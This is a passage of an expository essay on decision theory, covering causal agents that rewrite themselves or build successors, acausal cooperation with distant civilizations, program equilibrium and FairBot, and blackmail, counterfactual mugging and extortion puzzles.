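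A CDT agent can commit its future copies to cooperate with each other even after they lose contact. Suppose that the agent rewrites itself and then sends copies off in two ships in opposite directions, and that the expansion of space eventually carries the ships out of contact for good. Each crew can still do things that the other would value. When the agent writes the new rule, it has good reason to make the crews cooperate, because the rule will causally affect both crews' later choices. They will keep cooperating after neither can affect the other, and by then their cooperation will be acausal, between agents outside each other's light cones.

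A CDT agent won't cooperate acausally with distant civilizations because nothing it does now can affect what they do. Distance itself isn't the barrier, since the agent will set up acausal cooperation among its own descendants, however far apart they end up. We and those civilizations have common origins in the early universe, but nobody was there to make a commitment on everyone's behalf.

### Would the agent build a fully logical successor?

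Son-of-CDT looks like an awkward compromise, and one might expect a CDT agent to build a successor that follows logical decision theory in every case instead. Suppose the agent wants as many paperclips as possible and has three options at 7am: stay in control, hand over to Son-of-CDT, or hand over to a fully logical agent with the same goal. The argument for the third option is that the fully logical agent would win more in Newcomblike problems that began before 7am and turn its winnings into paperclips, and the CDT agent can bring this about only by choosing that option.

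An illustrative calculation shows where this goes wrong. Let every dollar buy one paperclip, and let *p* be the agent's probability that a predictor who scanned it at 6am has already filled the opaque box. By causal expected utility, the options are worth:

| Problem | Stay in control | Son-of-CDT | Fully logical successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, scan after 7am | 11,000 | 990,000 | 990,000 |
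| Newcomb's problem, scan at 6am | 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 | 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 | 1,000,000*p* |
| Donation game with 19 distant players | 5 + 2E[*k*] | 5 + 2E[*k*] | 2E[*k*] |

The CDT agent agrees that agents who choose the third option usually find the box full, and learning that it was about to choose that option would be very good news to it. But when it calculates the effects of that choice, *p* has the same value in all three columns, so the fully logical successor only gives up 1,000 paperclips. Against the distant players, that successor gives up 5 more. Son-of-CDT does at least as well as the other two in every row.

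Starting up a new agent does not make Omega revise the prediction and refill the box. The argument for the third option is tempting because it is easy to assume that it does. Even if it did, the contents of the box would be an effect of the handover, so son-of-CDT would also take one box and the third option would have no advantage.

CDT evaluates changes an agent makes to itself by the same formula as its acts in the outside world. So the objection also can't be defended by saying that a CDT agent would never bind itself to act on old correlations but might create another agent that did. An agent that can rewrite itself freely is much like a series of agents, each choosing the next. If it would choose a fully logical successor, it would also rewrite itself into one.

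The agent could still prefer the third option for incidental reasons. Son-of-CDT has to track which correlations are downstream of the handover, which might be hard to program. If that burden outweighed what the fully logical agent would lose on old predictors and distant strangers, a CDT agent would choose the fully logical agent and accept those losses. Some distant civilizations would benefit as a side effect.

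### Determinism and the shared past

A more philosophical objection is that we may not be able to hold distant agents' choices fixed while we vary the agent's. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the laws and the complete state of the early universe together fix everything that happens later. So if the agent in fact keeps CDT, it would have modified itself only if the early universe had been different or something had broken the laws. Distant civilizations grew out of the same early universe, so if it had been different, they might have chosen differently too.

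Arbital's defence of logical decision theory reports a related observation by the writer Gary Drescher. He says that by raising your hand today, you can control a fact about the universe a billion years ago, namely that its state then would lead to your raising your hand now.

Causal decision theorists usually reply by holding the past fixed and allowing the laws to be violated. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, sets out the account David Lewis gave in 1979. To find out what would happen if an agent did something it doesn't actually do, we consider a possible world that matches ours until the act or shortly before it. There, a small violation of our laws, which Lewis called a miracle, makes the agent act differently. After that, the laws hold without exception. Here, the miracle might be a few transistors switching the wrong way in the agent's processor. The differences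 spread from there no faster than light, so everything outside the future light cone goes exactly as it does in our world, and the bracket is zero even though the universe is deterministic.

Some philosophers prefer to keep the laws fixed and let the past vary (Kment cites Jeremy Goodman and Cian Dorr). On this view, if the agent had modified itself, the whole history of the universe would have been different, though Kment notes that the differences might be very small. These differences don't seem to help the objection. A slightly different arrangement of particles in the early universe might make a distant civilization more cooperative, less cooperative, or neither, and determinism alone gives no reason to expect it to be more cooperative. To get a useful correlation, we must also assume that the civilization reasons as the agent does. EDT and logical decision theories already rely on that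 similarity, whether or not the laws are deterministic.

Holding the past fixed does have a price. Kment discusses a bet that the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together guarantee that you don't raise your arm now. You are certain of determinism, and your payoffs are:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Raise your arm** | $10 | −$1 |
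| **Don't raise it** | $1 | −$10 |

If you raise your arm, P must be false and you lose $1. If you don't, P must be true and you win $1, so not raising it seems obviously right. But P is about the past and the laws of nature, which you can't affect, so a CDT agent gives it the same probability for both acts. Raising the arm is $9 better whether P is true or false, so the agent raises it and loses $1.

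Adam Elga used cases like this to construct a proof against CDT, and Fusco wrote her paper in reply. Suppose you are very confident in a deterministic theory D. In Elga's first problem, raising your hand is a bet that D is true and keeping it down is a bet that D is false, so it seems clear that you should raise it. In the second, you get a large sum if the early universe was in a state from which D predicts that you raise your hand, and a small extra sum for keeping your hand down. This is Newcomb's problem with the laws of nature as the predictor, so a causal theorist keeps the hand down. Elga proved that no single set of probabilities can make both choices best by the causal formula if you give no probability, even in supposition, to combinations that D rules out.

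Fusco answers that a causal agent needn't use the same probabilities in both problems. As it deliberates, its beliefs about what it will do change, and its beliefs about what the predictor foresaw change with them. How they change depends on the prizes. In her example, you live in Hoboken, can take a free bus to Secaucus, and are 75% sure that an excellent predictor expects you to stay. In one problem, the predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay and $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go. Staying is worth $7.50 to you and going is worth $3.75, so you lean towards staying, become surer that the $10 is there, and stay. In the other, she has paid $20 into your bank account if she expected you to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. You go, because going is worth $5 more at every stage of your deliberation. You start both problems with the same beliefs but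 end with different ones, and CDT recommends each choice without contradiction.

This defence doesn't weaken the argument about distant civilizations. In both problems, facts you can't affect keep their probability when you suppose that you stay or go, and that probability changes only as you learn what you are likely to do. The player in the distant donation game updates in the same way, and the gap stays at $5 throughout.

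Kment draws a different lesson from Ahmed's cases. He thinks that CDT gets them wrong, and proposes a hybrid. An agent evaluates her options as EDT does on the assumption that facts beyond her influence determine her act, and as CDT does on the assumption that they don't. She then takes a weighted average of the two evaluations, with weights that depend on how likely she thinks each assumption is. Suppose the player expects all 19 distant players to match her choice, and gives the determined case a weight of *w*. Sending C is better by $33 on the evidential evaluation and worse by $5 on the causal one, so its overall advantage is 38*w* − 5 dollars. This is positive once *w* is above about 13%, so she would cooperate even if she gave determinism a fairly small weight.

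But an agent that follows CDT has not yet accepted Kment's theory, and would judge it like any other rule, by the effects of adopting it. In games with distant players, the only effect the agent would find is that it loses $5.

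## Commitments the other side cannot observe

A commitment can change what another player does only through what that player learns about it. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. Announcing that he won't go higher doesn't help, because the seller knows that he would. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, so the seller does best to accept $16,000.

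The bet works only if the seller finds out about it. A seller who doesn't know about it will hold out for more, and the buyer will lose a house he wanted. Schelling calls such a commitment "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the buyer can make it evident to the seller.

Schelling also imagined a culture in which swearing an oath makes an offer final. Face to face, whoever swears first wins. If the two sides bargain by letter, an oath binds its writer on signing, but the other side can't know about it until the letter arrives. Both may sign incompatible offers, and then there is no sale, even if each knows exactly what the other would have settled for. When the two letters cross in the post, neither oath has affected the other, just as if the writers had signed them outside each other's light cones.

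Threats also require a way to communicate. Schelling suggested, not very seriously, that a law immediately confining a kidnap victim's friends and relatives would ruin the kidnapper's business, because he would have nobody to send his demands to. By the same reasoning, a CDT agent has no more reason to commit to threatening a civilization it cannot reach than to helping one.

### A leader whose move is hard to see

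Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens to a commitment that the other player sees imperfectly. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, which has these payoffs, with the leader's first:

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

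If the two move at the same time, the leader plays C, which pays 1 more than S whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and also plays C, so each gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, her best reply is to match it. The leader then gets 5 from S and 4 from C, and so commits to S.

Now suppose that the follower sees only a signal of the leader's move, and that the signal is wrong 1% of the time. There is then no equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone) in which the leader is certain to play S. If the follower expected S, she would treat any C signal as an error and play S anyway, so the leader could switch to C and get 6. If she expects C, she also dismisses an S signal, and the leader can do no better than C. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes is therefore C, C, as if the leader could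 not commit. This holds however small the error rate is, and Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first.

In many standard games, according to *The Fragility of Commitment*, commitment also loses its value if the follower must give up a little of her payoff to observe the leader's action. Both players then get the payoffs they would get if she couldn't observe it at all.

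Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomized strategies. If players may randomize and the noise is small, there is always another equilibrium close to the commitment outcome. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give formulas for this equilibrium in a game with slightly different payoffs, and the formulas also fit Bagwell's game. With an error rate of ε, the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε. The follower always plays S after an S signal, and plays S with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε) after a C signal.

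At an error rate of 1%, the leader plays S 99% of the time. A C signal is then equally likely to be right or wrong, so the follower is indifferent between her two replies to it, and she replies with S about 49% of the time. The leader gets 4.99 on average, almost the full 5.

Huck and Müller also ran the game with students, with 20 leaders and 20 followers at each noise level. With 1% noise, 19 of the 20 leaders played S in the fifth round, and 18 of their 19 followers replied with S. With 10% noise, the number of leaders playing S rose from 7 in the first round to 14 in the fifth. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) explains why Bagwell's result is unlikely to hold in practice. The follower in Bagwell's model ignores the signal because she is already certain of the leader's move, and people are rarely that certain about something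 they haven't seen.

So commitments can survive some noise, but the signal has to carry enough information. If the follower does what the signal indicates, S earns the leader 5 − 2ε and C earns 4 + 2ε, so S is better only when ε is below 25%. Turocy finds that the equilibrium with a high chance of commitment disappears at the same point. The condition for S to be better is the earlier inequality for adopting a cooperative rule, with *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and a bracket of 1 − 2ε. When ε reaches 50%, the signal is no better than a coin toss and the bracket is zero. The leader then plays C, however the dispute over randomized strategies is resolved.

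With a distant civilization, the question is usually whether any news arrives, not how garbled it is. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyze a game in which the follower sees the leader's move perfectly with probability *p* and otherwise sees nothing. Suppose a follower who sees nothing expects the leader not to commit. The leader then gets 6 by not committing. By committing, the leader gets 7 if the follower sees the move and 4 if she doesn't, or 4 + 3*p* on average. Committing is better only if *p* is above two thirds, and at *p* = 0 it leaves the leader 2 worse off.

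### Programs that read each other's code

A computer program can be a visible commitment because another program can read it. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gives a program to a computer that runs both and lets each read the other's text. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate and, with the payoffs used for the twins, get 2 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is stable even though they meet only once. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

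The trick is fragile, since adding a comment to one of the programs makes both defect. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) suggests a program that cooperates with some small probability and otherwise does whatever the opponent does against it. FairBot, from *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), instead looks for a proof, no longer than a fixed limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't, so no defector can exploit it.

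Two FairBots cooperate when they meet if the limit on their proof searches is high enough. This isn't obvious, because each needs a proof of the other's cooperation before it will cooperate. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and none of them answered correctly at first. Most expected both searches to run out and both programs to defect.

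The proof uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Roughly, if we can prove that a short enough proof of a statement would guarantee its truth, then we can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If a proof of it exists within the length limit, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. We can prove this from FairBot's code, so by the theorem we can also prove that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. Critch showed that the result extends to pairs of different programs, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will.

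Critch presents this as a challenge to CDT. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time. Neither printout can affect the other, so by causal reasoning each program would do better to print D. But a program that printed D would not be FairBot, and its opponent would have found no proof that it cooperates. Each FairBot benefits from its own cooperation because the other has read its code and proved that it will cooperate. Critch points out that this causal pathway comes before the decision.

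A CDT agent can use that pathway if it acts early enough. Before the agents exchange programs, it can choose to send either its present code or FairBot's. If its opponent is a FairBot, sending its present code leads to a payoff of 1, because the opponent will find no proof of cooperation, while sending FairBot's code leads to a payoff of 2. The agent therefore has an ordinary causal reason to become a FairBot. The transfer lets its choice of code affect what its opponent does, as the copying did in the twin prisoner's dilemma. An agent that is still using CDT after the transfer defects.

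Sending source code isn't always enough, because the recipient also has to understand it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code but analyzed it so unreliably that the top finishers ignored it. Changing one's program doesn't affect the choices of an opponent that ignores code, just as it doesn't affect those of an agent outside one's light cone.

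### When each side has to infer the other's code

Civilizations that cannot exchange code might still try to infer each other's by estimating which decision rules evolution tends to produce, which rules intelligent machines tend to settle on, and how common each is likely to be.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) provides a convenient way to describe this. In its version of the program game, a program receives a belief about its opponent's program, in the form of a probability for each program the opponent might have submitted. A "transparency map" specifies which belief it receives for each program the opponent could submit. Under full transparency, the belief is certainty about the real program. If the map is constant, the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, so the opponent is in effect choosing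 an action in the ordinary game, and in the prisoner's dilemma the better action is to defect.

A belief can be accurate even if our agent's choice doesn't affect it. Suppose a distant civilization has concluded, from what it knows about physics and evolution, that agents like ours nearly always become FairBots, and therefore cooperates with them. Becoming a FairBot and cooperating still lowers our agent's payoff by 1, because rewriting its code doesn't change the evidence behind the civilization's conclusion.

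The more accurate the civilization is at such inferences, the more evidence an EDT agent would get from its own change about what the civilization has inferred. This accuracy makes no difference to a CDT agent.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* suggests that two players with similar strategies of conditional cooperation will recognize each other's strategies and cooperate "even without causal interaction". But in that game each player can read the other's strategy, so what one reads depends on what the other has adopted. Without that dependence, two civilizations that already had such strategies might still cooperate if they guessed correctly about each other, but a CDT agent would gain nothing by adopting one.

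### Ignorance and lack of influence

The main obstacle to cooperating with distant civilizations is that we cannot affect them. We also know little about them, but learning more would not enable us to affect them.

If our agent learned the complete program that governs how a distant civilization treats strangers, and everything the civilization believes about them, it could calculate whether the civilization cooperates. Cooperating would still lower the agent's payoff by 1 either way. This knowledge would also remove an EDT agent's reason to cooperate, much as the postal worker's prediction did in the donation game.

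The opposite case is a civilization that the agent knows almost nothing about but can reach with a signal before it makes its choice. The agent could adopt a rule of cooperating with this civilization and transmit its new code. Let *q* be the probability that the civilization is responsive, meaning that it would read the code and cooperate if and only if it could prove that the agent cooperates. The change then raises the chance that the civilization cooperates by *q*, so the agent gains 2*q* in expectation and loses 1.

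| Value to the agent of adopting the cooperative rule | Unsure whether the civilization is responsive | Knows that it is | Knows that it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The code arrives in time** | 2*q* − 1 | +1 | −1 |
| **The code cannot arrive** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If the code can arrive, the agent has reason to learn more about the civilization, because what it learns may change its decision. Otherwise, nothing it could learn about the civilization's character would make the change worthwhile. Schelling's letter writers were in the same position until the post came, even though they knew each other's limits exactly.

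## Predictors who rely on information older than the commitment

Some predictors can reach the agent and do it great harm, but they decide how to treat it by studying an earlier version of it. Changing its decision rule now would not change what they have already seen. A CDT agent therefore treats their predictions much as it treats the choices of a distant civilization, as something its self-modification cannot affect, even if the predictors are nearby.

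Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the danger with a problem they call Counterfactual Blackmail. An artificial agent has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher gets hold of its source code, which lets her predict its behaviour perfectly. She has also written a virus that would crash the market, costing her and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day and then activates unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher hates risk, so she will release it only if she is quite sure that the agent will pay.

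Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. She would not have released it against an agent that refuses to pay.

A CDT agent that anticipates this early enough can protect itself by committing to refuse before the researcher gets its code. When she reads the code, she learns that the agent won't pay, so she doesn't use the virus. The commitment saves the agent $100 million, so it would pay almost that much for the chance to make it. An updateless version of CDT refuses even if it never had the chance to commit.

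### Retro Blackmail

Retro Blackmail differs from this only in that the researcher has the agent's source code from before any change it might make to itself. The agent knows about her scheme and can still rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus. She knows this too, so she uses the original code to predict whether it will do so.

Call the protective change, which would make the agent refuse all such demands, the patch. A CDT agent considers what the researcher is studying, which is in effect a copy of itself started from the original code. Applying the patch now has no effect on what that copy does. The agent's losses, in millions of dollars, are:

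| | Copy applies the patch, so no virus | Copy declines it, so the virus comes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent applies the patch** | 0 | 150 |
| **Agent declines it** | 0 | 100 |

If the copy applies the patch, the agent is safe without it. If the copy declines, the researcher will release the virus anyway, and an agent that can still give in will lose $50 million less than a patched one. The patch never helps the agent and sometimes leaves it worse off, so the agent declines it. The researcher has foreseen this, and so releases the virus.

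The agent would even pay to avoid the patch. If it thinks the copy will decline with probability *r*, the patch costs it 50*r* million dollars in expectation. Soares and Fallenstein note that *r* could consistently be 1, depending on how one draws the causal graph. The agent would then pay $49 million to avoid the patch and another $100 million to the researcher, losing $149 million in total. By its own reckoning it has saved a million dollars, because with the patch it would have refused her demand and lost $150 million.

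Soares and Fallenstein want a decision theory that supports the opposite reasoning. The copy is an instance of the same agent considering the same patch, so it will reach the same conclusion. If the agent applies the patch, so does the copy, and anyone who studies the original code will expect a refusal. If the agent doesn't apply it, neither does the copy, and the blackmail goes ahead. Only the outcomes in the top left and bottom right cells of the table are then possible. The agent compares losing nothing with losing $100 million and applies the patch.

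This argument holds even if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose the researcher predicts the agent's response wrongly with probability *e*, whatever that response is. An agent with the patch gets the virus only when she is wrong, and loses 150*e* million on average. An agent without it gets the virus only when she is right, and loses 100(1 − *e*) million on average. By the second line of reasoning, the patch is worth applying if she errs less than 40% of the time. A CDT agent declines it at any error rate, because the patch has no effect on her prediction.

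### The age of the information

Soares and Fallenstein point out that a CDT agent would decline the patch even if it got the chance before the researcher had seen anything, because she will eventually see the original version. So someone who finds an archived copy of the original code many years later can still use it against the agent, or against a successor that the agent has built in the meantime.

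The programmers who wrote the original code could have prevented this, because their code affects both the agent and the researcher's prediction. Even a programmer who reasons causally would therefore make the agent refuse from the start. But once the agent exists, according to its own causal graph, it cannot influence what the original code does when someone else runs it.

Choosing between policies doesn't make the agent refuse in Retro Blackmail either. Let *v* be the probability that the virus comes. The expected cost is 100*v* million for a policy of paying and 150*v* million for a policy of refusing. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the researcher's prediction depends on the policy, so choosing to refuse lowers *v* from 1 to 0. In Retro Blackmail, the prediction depends on the original code, which the policy doesn't affect, so *v* is the same either way and paying is cheaper. Soares and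 Fallenstein conclude that updateless CDT pays the retro-blackmailer. To refuse, an agent must also take into account what its choice logically implies about the copy.

*On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) rejects functional decision theory's advice to refuse blackmail. A causal theorist can say that once the demand has arrived, the agent can no longer avoid receiving it, and refusing only makes things worse. An agent that accepts this can still wish it had committed to refusing earlier, but in Retro Blackmail it had no earlier chance to do so.

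Ignoring correlations can also protect an agent from blackmail. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, an agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts how the agent would respond to a message asking for $100 million. She sends the message only if there is no scandal and she expects the agent to pay, or if there is one and she expects it to refuse. She explains all this in the message. An EDT agent pays, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. A CDT agent sees that paying can't affect whether there is a scandal, so it refuses.

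With these numbers, an agent that pays can expect to lose about $100.2 million in total, and one that refuses about $0.6 million. In this case the CDT agent does not need a patch, and the researcher's old copy of its code does not help her.

### Counterfactual mugging

Agents do well in the blackmail cases if predictors expect them to refuse, but in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging they do well if a predictor expects them to pay. Omega, the reliable predictor from the donation game, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after tails.

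Once Omega says that the coin landed tails, paying only loses the agent $100. Neither a CDT agent nor an EDT agent pays, since both already know they can't get the $10,000. Before the toss, however, being an agent that pays has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

A CDT agent commits itself to paying only if the commitment can influence Omega's prediction:

| When the agent can commit itself | Does this change the prediction? | Value of committing |
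|---|---|---|
| Before Omega studies it, with the result unknown | Yes | +$4,950 |
| After Omega has studied it, with the result unknown | No | −$50 |
| After it learns that the coin landed tails | Too late to matter | −$100 |

Committing is worth $4,950 even if the coin landed last week, as long as the agent hasn't heard the result and Omega hasn't yet made its prediction. Omega doesn't have to be very reliable. If the commitment raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by δ, the agent gains 5,000δ dollars and loses $50, so it commits whenever δ is above 1%. But if Omega works from a snapshot that it took before the commitment, δ is zero and the agent keeps its $100.

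Suppose a CDT agent can build a successor to play in its place, but Omega has already predicted from the agent's code what kind of successor it will build. The agent will still build one that keeps the $100, because whichever kind Omega predicted, that choice leaves the agent $50 better off on average than building one that pays.

Oesterheld argues for making agents updateless, and an updateless agent can pay even after it learns that the coin landed tails. But an agent that calculates the effects of its policies causally will pay only if Omega's prediction depends on its policy.

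### Extortion by alien AIs

Critics of CDT have imagined extortion on a much larger scale. An AI that began as a CDT agent and has since rewritten itself may one day meet an AI built by aliens. Before they meet, the alien AI could alter itself so that it will start a war with any CDT-descended AI that doesn't hand over 99% of its resources, even if the war destroys them both. The CDT-descended AI would then hand over the 99%, because refusing would leave it with nothing.

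The CDT agent could try to prevent this by making itself refuse all such demands. If the alien AI will inspect it before deciding whether to become an extortionist, this could save the 99% it would otherwise give up. But the alien AI might instead base its decision on what it can infer about how CDT agents rewrite themselves. Refusing would then have no effect on the threat, and the agent would lose everything instead of 99%.

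One reply is that aliens could make the same threat against AIs of any other design, including those that follow updateless decision theory. The critics answer that such threats might not benefit the aliens. An updateless AI would take into account the logical connection between its response and the alien AI's prediction of that response. It might therefore refuse, and an alien AI that foresaw this would gain nothing from the threat. But the CDT-descended AI takes the alien AI's commitment as given. The critics' answer is tentative because nobody has fully specified updateless decision theory.

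The threat also works only if the victim believes it, so the extortionist has to prove what its source code is. The victim could lend the extortionist a secure device, use it to record the extortionist rewriting itself, and then take it back. But this would give the victim advance warning, and a CDT agent could rewrite itself before handing over the device, while its new code could still influence what the extortionist did.

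To avoid giving any warning, the extortionist would have to rely on the victim to work out the extortionist's code unaided. A powerful enough AI might be able to deduce the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, then simulate everything up to the other AI's creation. But from such a simulation, an AI could learn only which parts of the universe are consistent with its observations, not which part it is in. Also, if quantum events are truly random, the laws and the initial state don't determine the other AI's code.

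These problems also limit what the extortionist can learn about its victim, though it may not need the victim's exact code. Knowing that the victim descends from a CDT agent and that such agents give in might be enough.

The same worry arises in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a way to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose an agent following a logical decision theory predictably rejects every offer below $9.99, because it has worked out that CDT agents and their successors will give in. A CDT agent then offers $9.99 and keeps a cent. It would gain nothing by building a successor that insists on an even split, because it expects the other player to keep rejecting such offers.

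This argument assumes that the other player knows where the successor came from. If the CDT agent can hide this, or leave the other player unsure, it has an ordinary causal reason to do so. It is also unclear which agents count as descendants of a CDT agent. If every agent created after the first CDT agent counts, then nearly everyone probably does, since some humans already follow CDT. And if the other player would treat some kinds of successor fairly, a CDT agent would try to build one of those.

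### Predictors who cannot foresee the change

In Retro Blackmail, the researcher can predict from the original code whether the agent will apply the patch. A predictor with less information might know how each decision theory behaves without knowing which one the agent will adopt.

In *Notes on Can you control the past*, a response to an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Soares distinguishes a person from the much simpler algorithm the person uses to make decisions. He imagines Omega's little sister, Omicron, who can't tell what you would draw on a whiteboard but can easily work out whether you would take one box in Newcomb's problem. She only has to reason correctly about your decision algorithm to do this, so in the relevant sense the algorithm was already running when she made her prediction.

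Soares says the box is full because the algorithm takes one box, and that you are a longer calculation that happens to contain the algorithm. He doesn't say that you yourself control what the predictor put in the box. He compares this to two people with calculators. One checks whether 7 divides 1331 and bets on the result. Later, the other checks whether 1331 is prime, which includes the same step. It would be odd to say that the longer calculation caused the bet.

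This assumes that the person already has a settled algorithm for Omicron to examine. A reader of the notes raised the case of someone still undecided between CDT and a logical decision theory. If Omicron knows what each theory recommends but cannot predict or observe which one this person will choose, the person has no incentive to adopt a logical theory that takes one box from Omicron.

Suppose she fills the box with probability *g*, regardless of which theory the person adopts. Adopting the pure logical theory and taking one box is worth 1,000,000*g* dollars. Adopting a rule that takes both of her boxes is worth $1,000 more. The person therefore does best with a rule that takes its own history into account, much as Son-of-CDT does, and this rule may differ from the pure logical theory. An EDT agent would make the same calculation, because here the choice of theory isn't even evidence about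 the box.

So causal and logical reasoning part company only over predictors who can foresee the change but whom the change does not affect:

| Predictor | Causal reason to adopt the new rule? | Logical reason to adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Studies the agent after the change | Yes | Yes |
| Has older information and can foresee the change | No | Yes |
| Has older information and cannot foresee the change | No | No |

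A distant civilization belongs in one of the last two rows. If it reasons enough like the agent that the agent's choice of rule is evidence about the civilization's choice, it belongs with the retro-blackmailer. Otherwise, even a logical decision theory gives the agent no reason to cooperate with it.

### What contact changes

A CDT agent's self-modification affects neither the retro-blackmailer's prediction nor the distant civilization's choice, so the bracketed term in the inequality for modifying is zero in both cases. Unlike the distant civilization, however, the blackmailer can later release a virus that harms the agent, and the agent can stop it by paying.

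A CDT agent therefore gives in to her, because its payment prevents a loss of $150 million. Suppose instead that a civilization beyond the agent's reach intends to cause suffering in its own region unless agents like ours foster art. Even if the agent worked this out and cared deeply about the suffering, fostering art would not prevent it, so a CDT agent ignores the threat, just as it ignores the prospect of a trade.

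Contact also gives the agent a chance to update the predictor's old information. Soares and Fallenstein stipulate that their researcher decides based on the agent's original code. But a real researcher would also lose $150 million if she released the virus and the agent then refused to pay, so she might want to check its present code first.

Suppose the agent thinks she will look with probability *n*, and will release the virus if she doesn't. If she looks and finds the patch, the agent saves the $100 million it would have paid. If she doesn't look, the patch costs it an extra $50 million. Applying the patch is therefore worth 100*n* − 50(1 − *n*) million dollars, which is positive when *n* is above one third. A CDT agent would then apply the patch and do what it could to make sure she saw it. With a distant civilization, *n* is zero for every choice the civilization makes before a signal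 from the agent could reach it.

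## Later copies, quantum branches and simulations

An agent does not need a signal to influence someone who starts out as a copy of it. In the donation game with copies and the case of the two ships, an early commitment causes every agent's choice, so the cooperation doesn't depend on later contact.

### Quantum branches

According to the Everett (many-worlds) interpretation of quantum mechanics, when a measurement has two possible results, both occur. The world splits into two branches, each with its own version of the experimenter, and for practical purposes the branches never affect each other again.

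Oesterheld points out that, on this view, large numbers of near-copies of every agent are constantly being created. If a CDT agent commits itself today, the commitment causally affects what its successors do in every branch that splits off later. He adds that an agent has a causal reason to make its future self of tomorrow cooperate with its future self 30 years from now. He concludes that a weaker version of his case for cooperation seems to apply even to causal decision theorists.

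Suppose an agent values art and the relief of suffering equally, wherever they occur. A quantum event tomorrow has two equally likely results, and its successor's resources and interests depend on which result the successor sees. In branch A, the successor gets 10 units of resources and comes to care only about art, which is plentiful there. In branch B, it gets 2 units and comes to care only about suffering, which is rare there. Nobody can move resources between the branches. Each unit of resources produces 1 unit of value if the successor spends it on its own cause, and 3 if it spends it on the other successor's cause, which is neglected in its branch.

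| | Branch A (10 units) | Branch B (2 units) | Value to the agent today |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each successor serves its own cause** | 10 of art | 2 of relief | 6 |
| **Each serves the other's cause** | 30 of relief | 6 of art | 18 |

The last column gives each branch a weight of ½. The agent commits both successors to the second row because this triples the value.

After the event, the successor in branch A would like to back out. Spending its 10 units on art produces 10 units of art whatever happens in branch B. Even if it took its own choice as perfect evidence of the other successor's, it would still refuse, because cooperating would produce only 6 units of art. So superrationality would fail here once the successors knew which branch they were in, unless they were also updateless. The earlier commitment avoids this problem because the agent made it before it knew which successor would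 be rich.

The agent would make the same commitment if only one of the two results were going to happen, because a 50% chance of each gives the same values of 6 and 18. Whether the Everett interpretation is true matters only after the event. If only branch A happens, the successor there gives up 10 units of art and gets none in return anywhere, much as the agent in counterfactual mugging hands over $100 after tails. If both branches exist, someone in branch B is producing 6 units of art.

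An agent that could fix its successors' goals could more simply make both keep valuing art and relief equally. Each would then spend its resources as in the second row without considering the other. Oesterheld similarly argues that agents with identical values hardly need superrational cooperation except to coordinate. Most near-copies of an agent will share most of its values, so it has less to gain from cooperating with them than with strangers.

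### Who inherits the commitment

When the agent's world splits, its neighbours and any civilization in a distant galaxy split too, but none of their versions inherits the agent's new rule. A neighbour might hear about the commitment and respond to it, and a student might learn the rule from the agent and adopt it. The commitment can influence these people through ordinary causation, but it can't influence the distant civilization, however many versions of it there are. Oesterheld therefore excludes other humans and extraterrestrials in faraway parts of the multiverse from the exception.

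The exception also leaves out some near-copies. If a branch split off yesterday, the agent's counterpart there may well make the same commitment this morning for the same reasons, but neither commitment causes the other. The counterpart is in the position of the 6am clone, so the two defect against each other despite their commitments. An agent that wants many partners among the branches should therefore commit as early as it can, because every hour of delay excludes the branches that split off in that hour.

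### What a common ancestor would want

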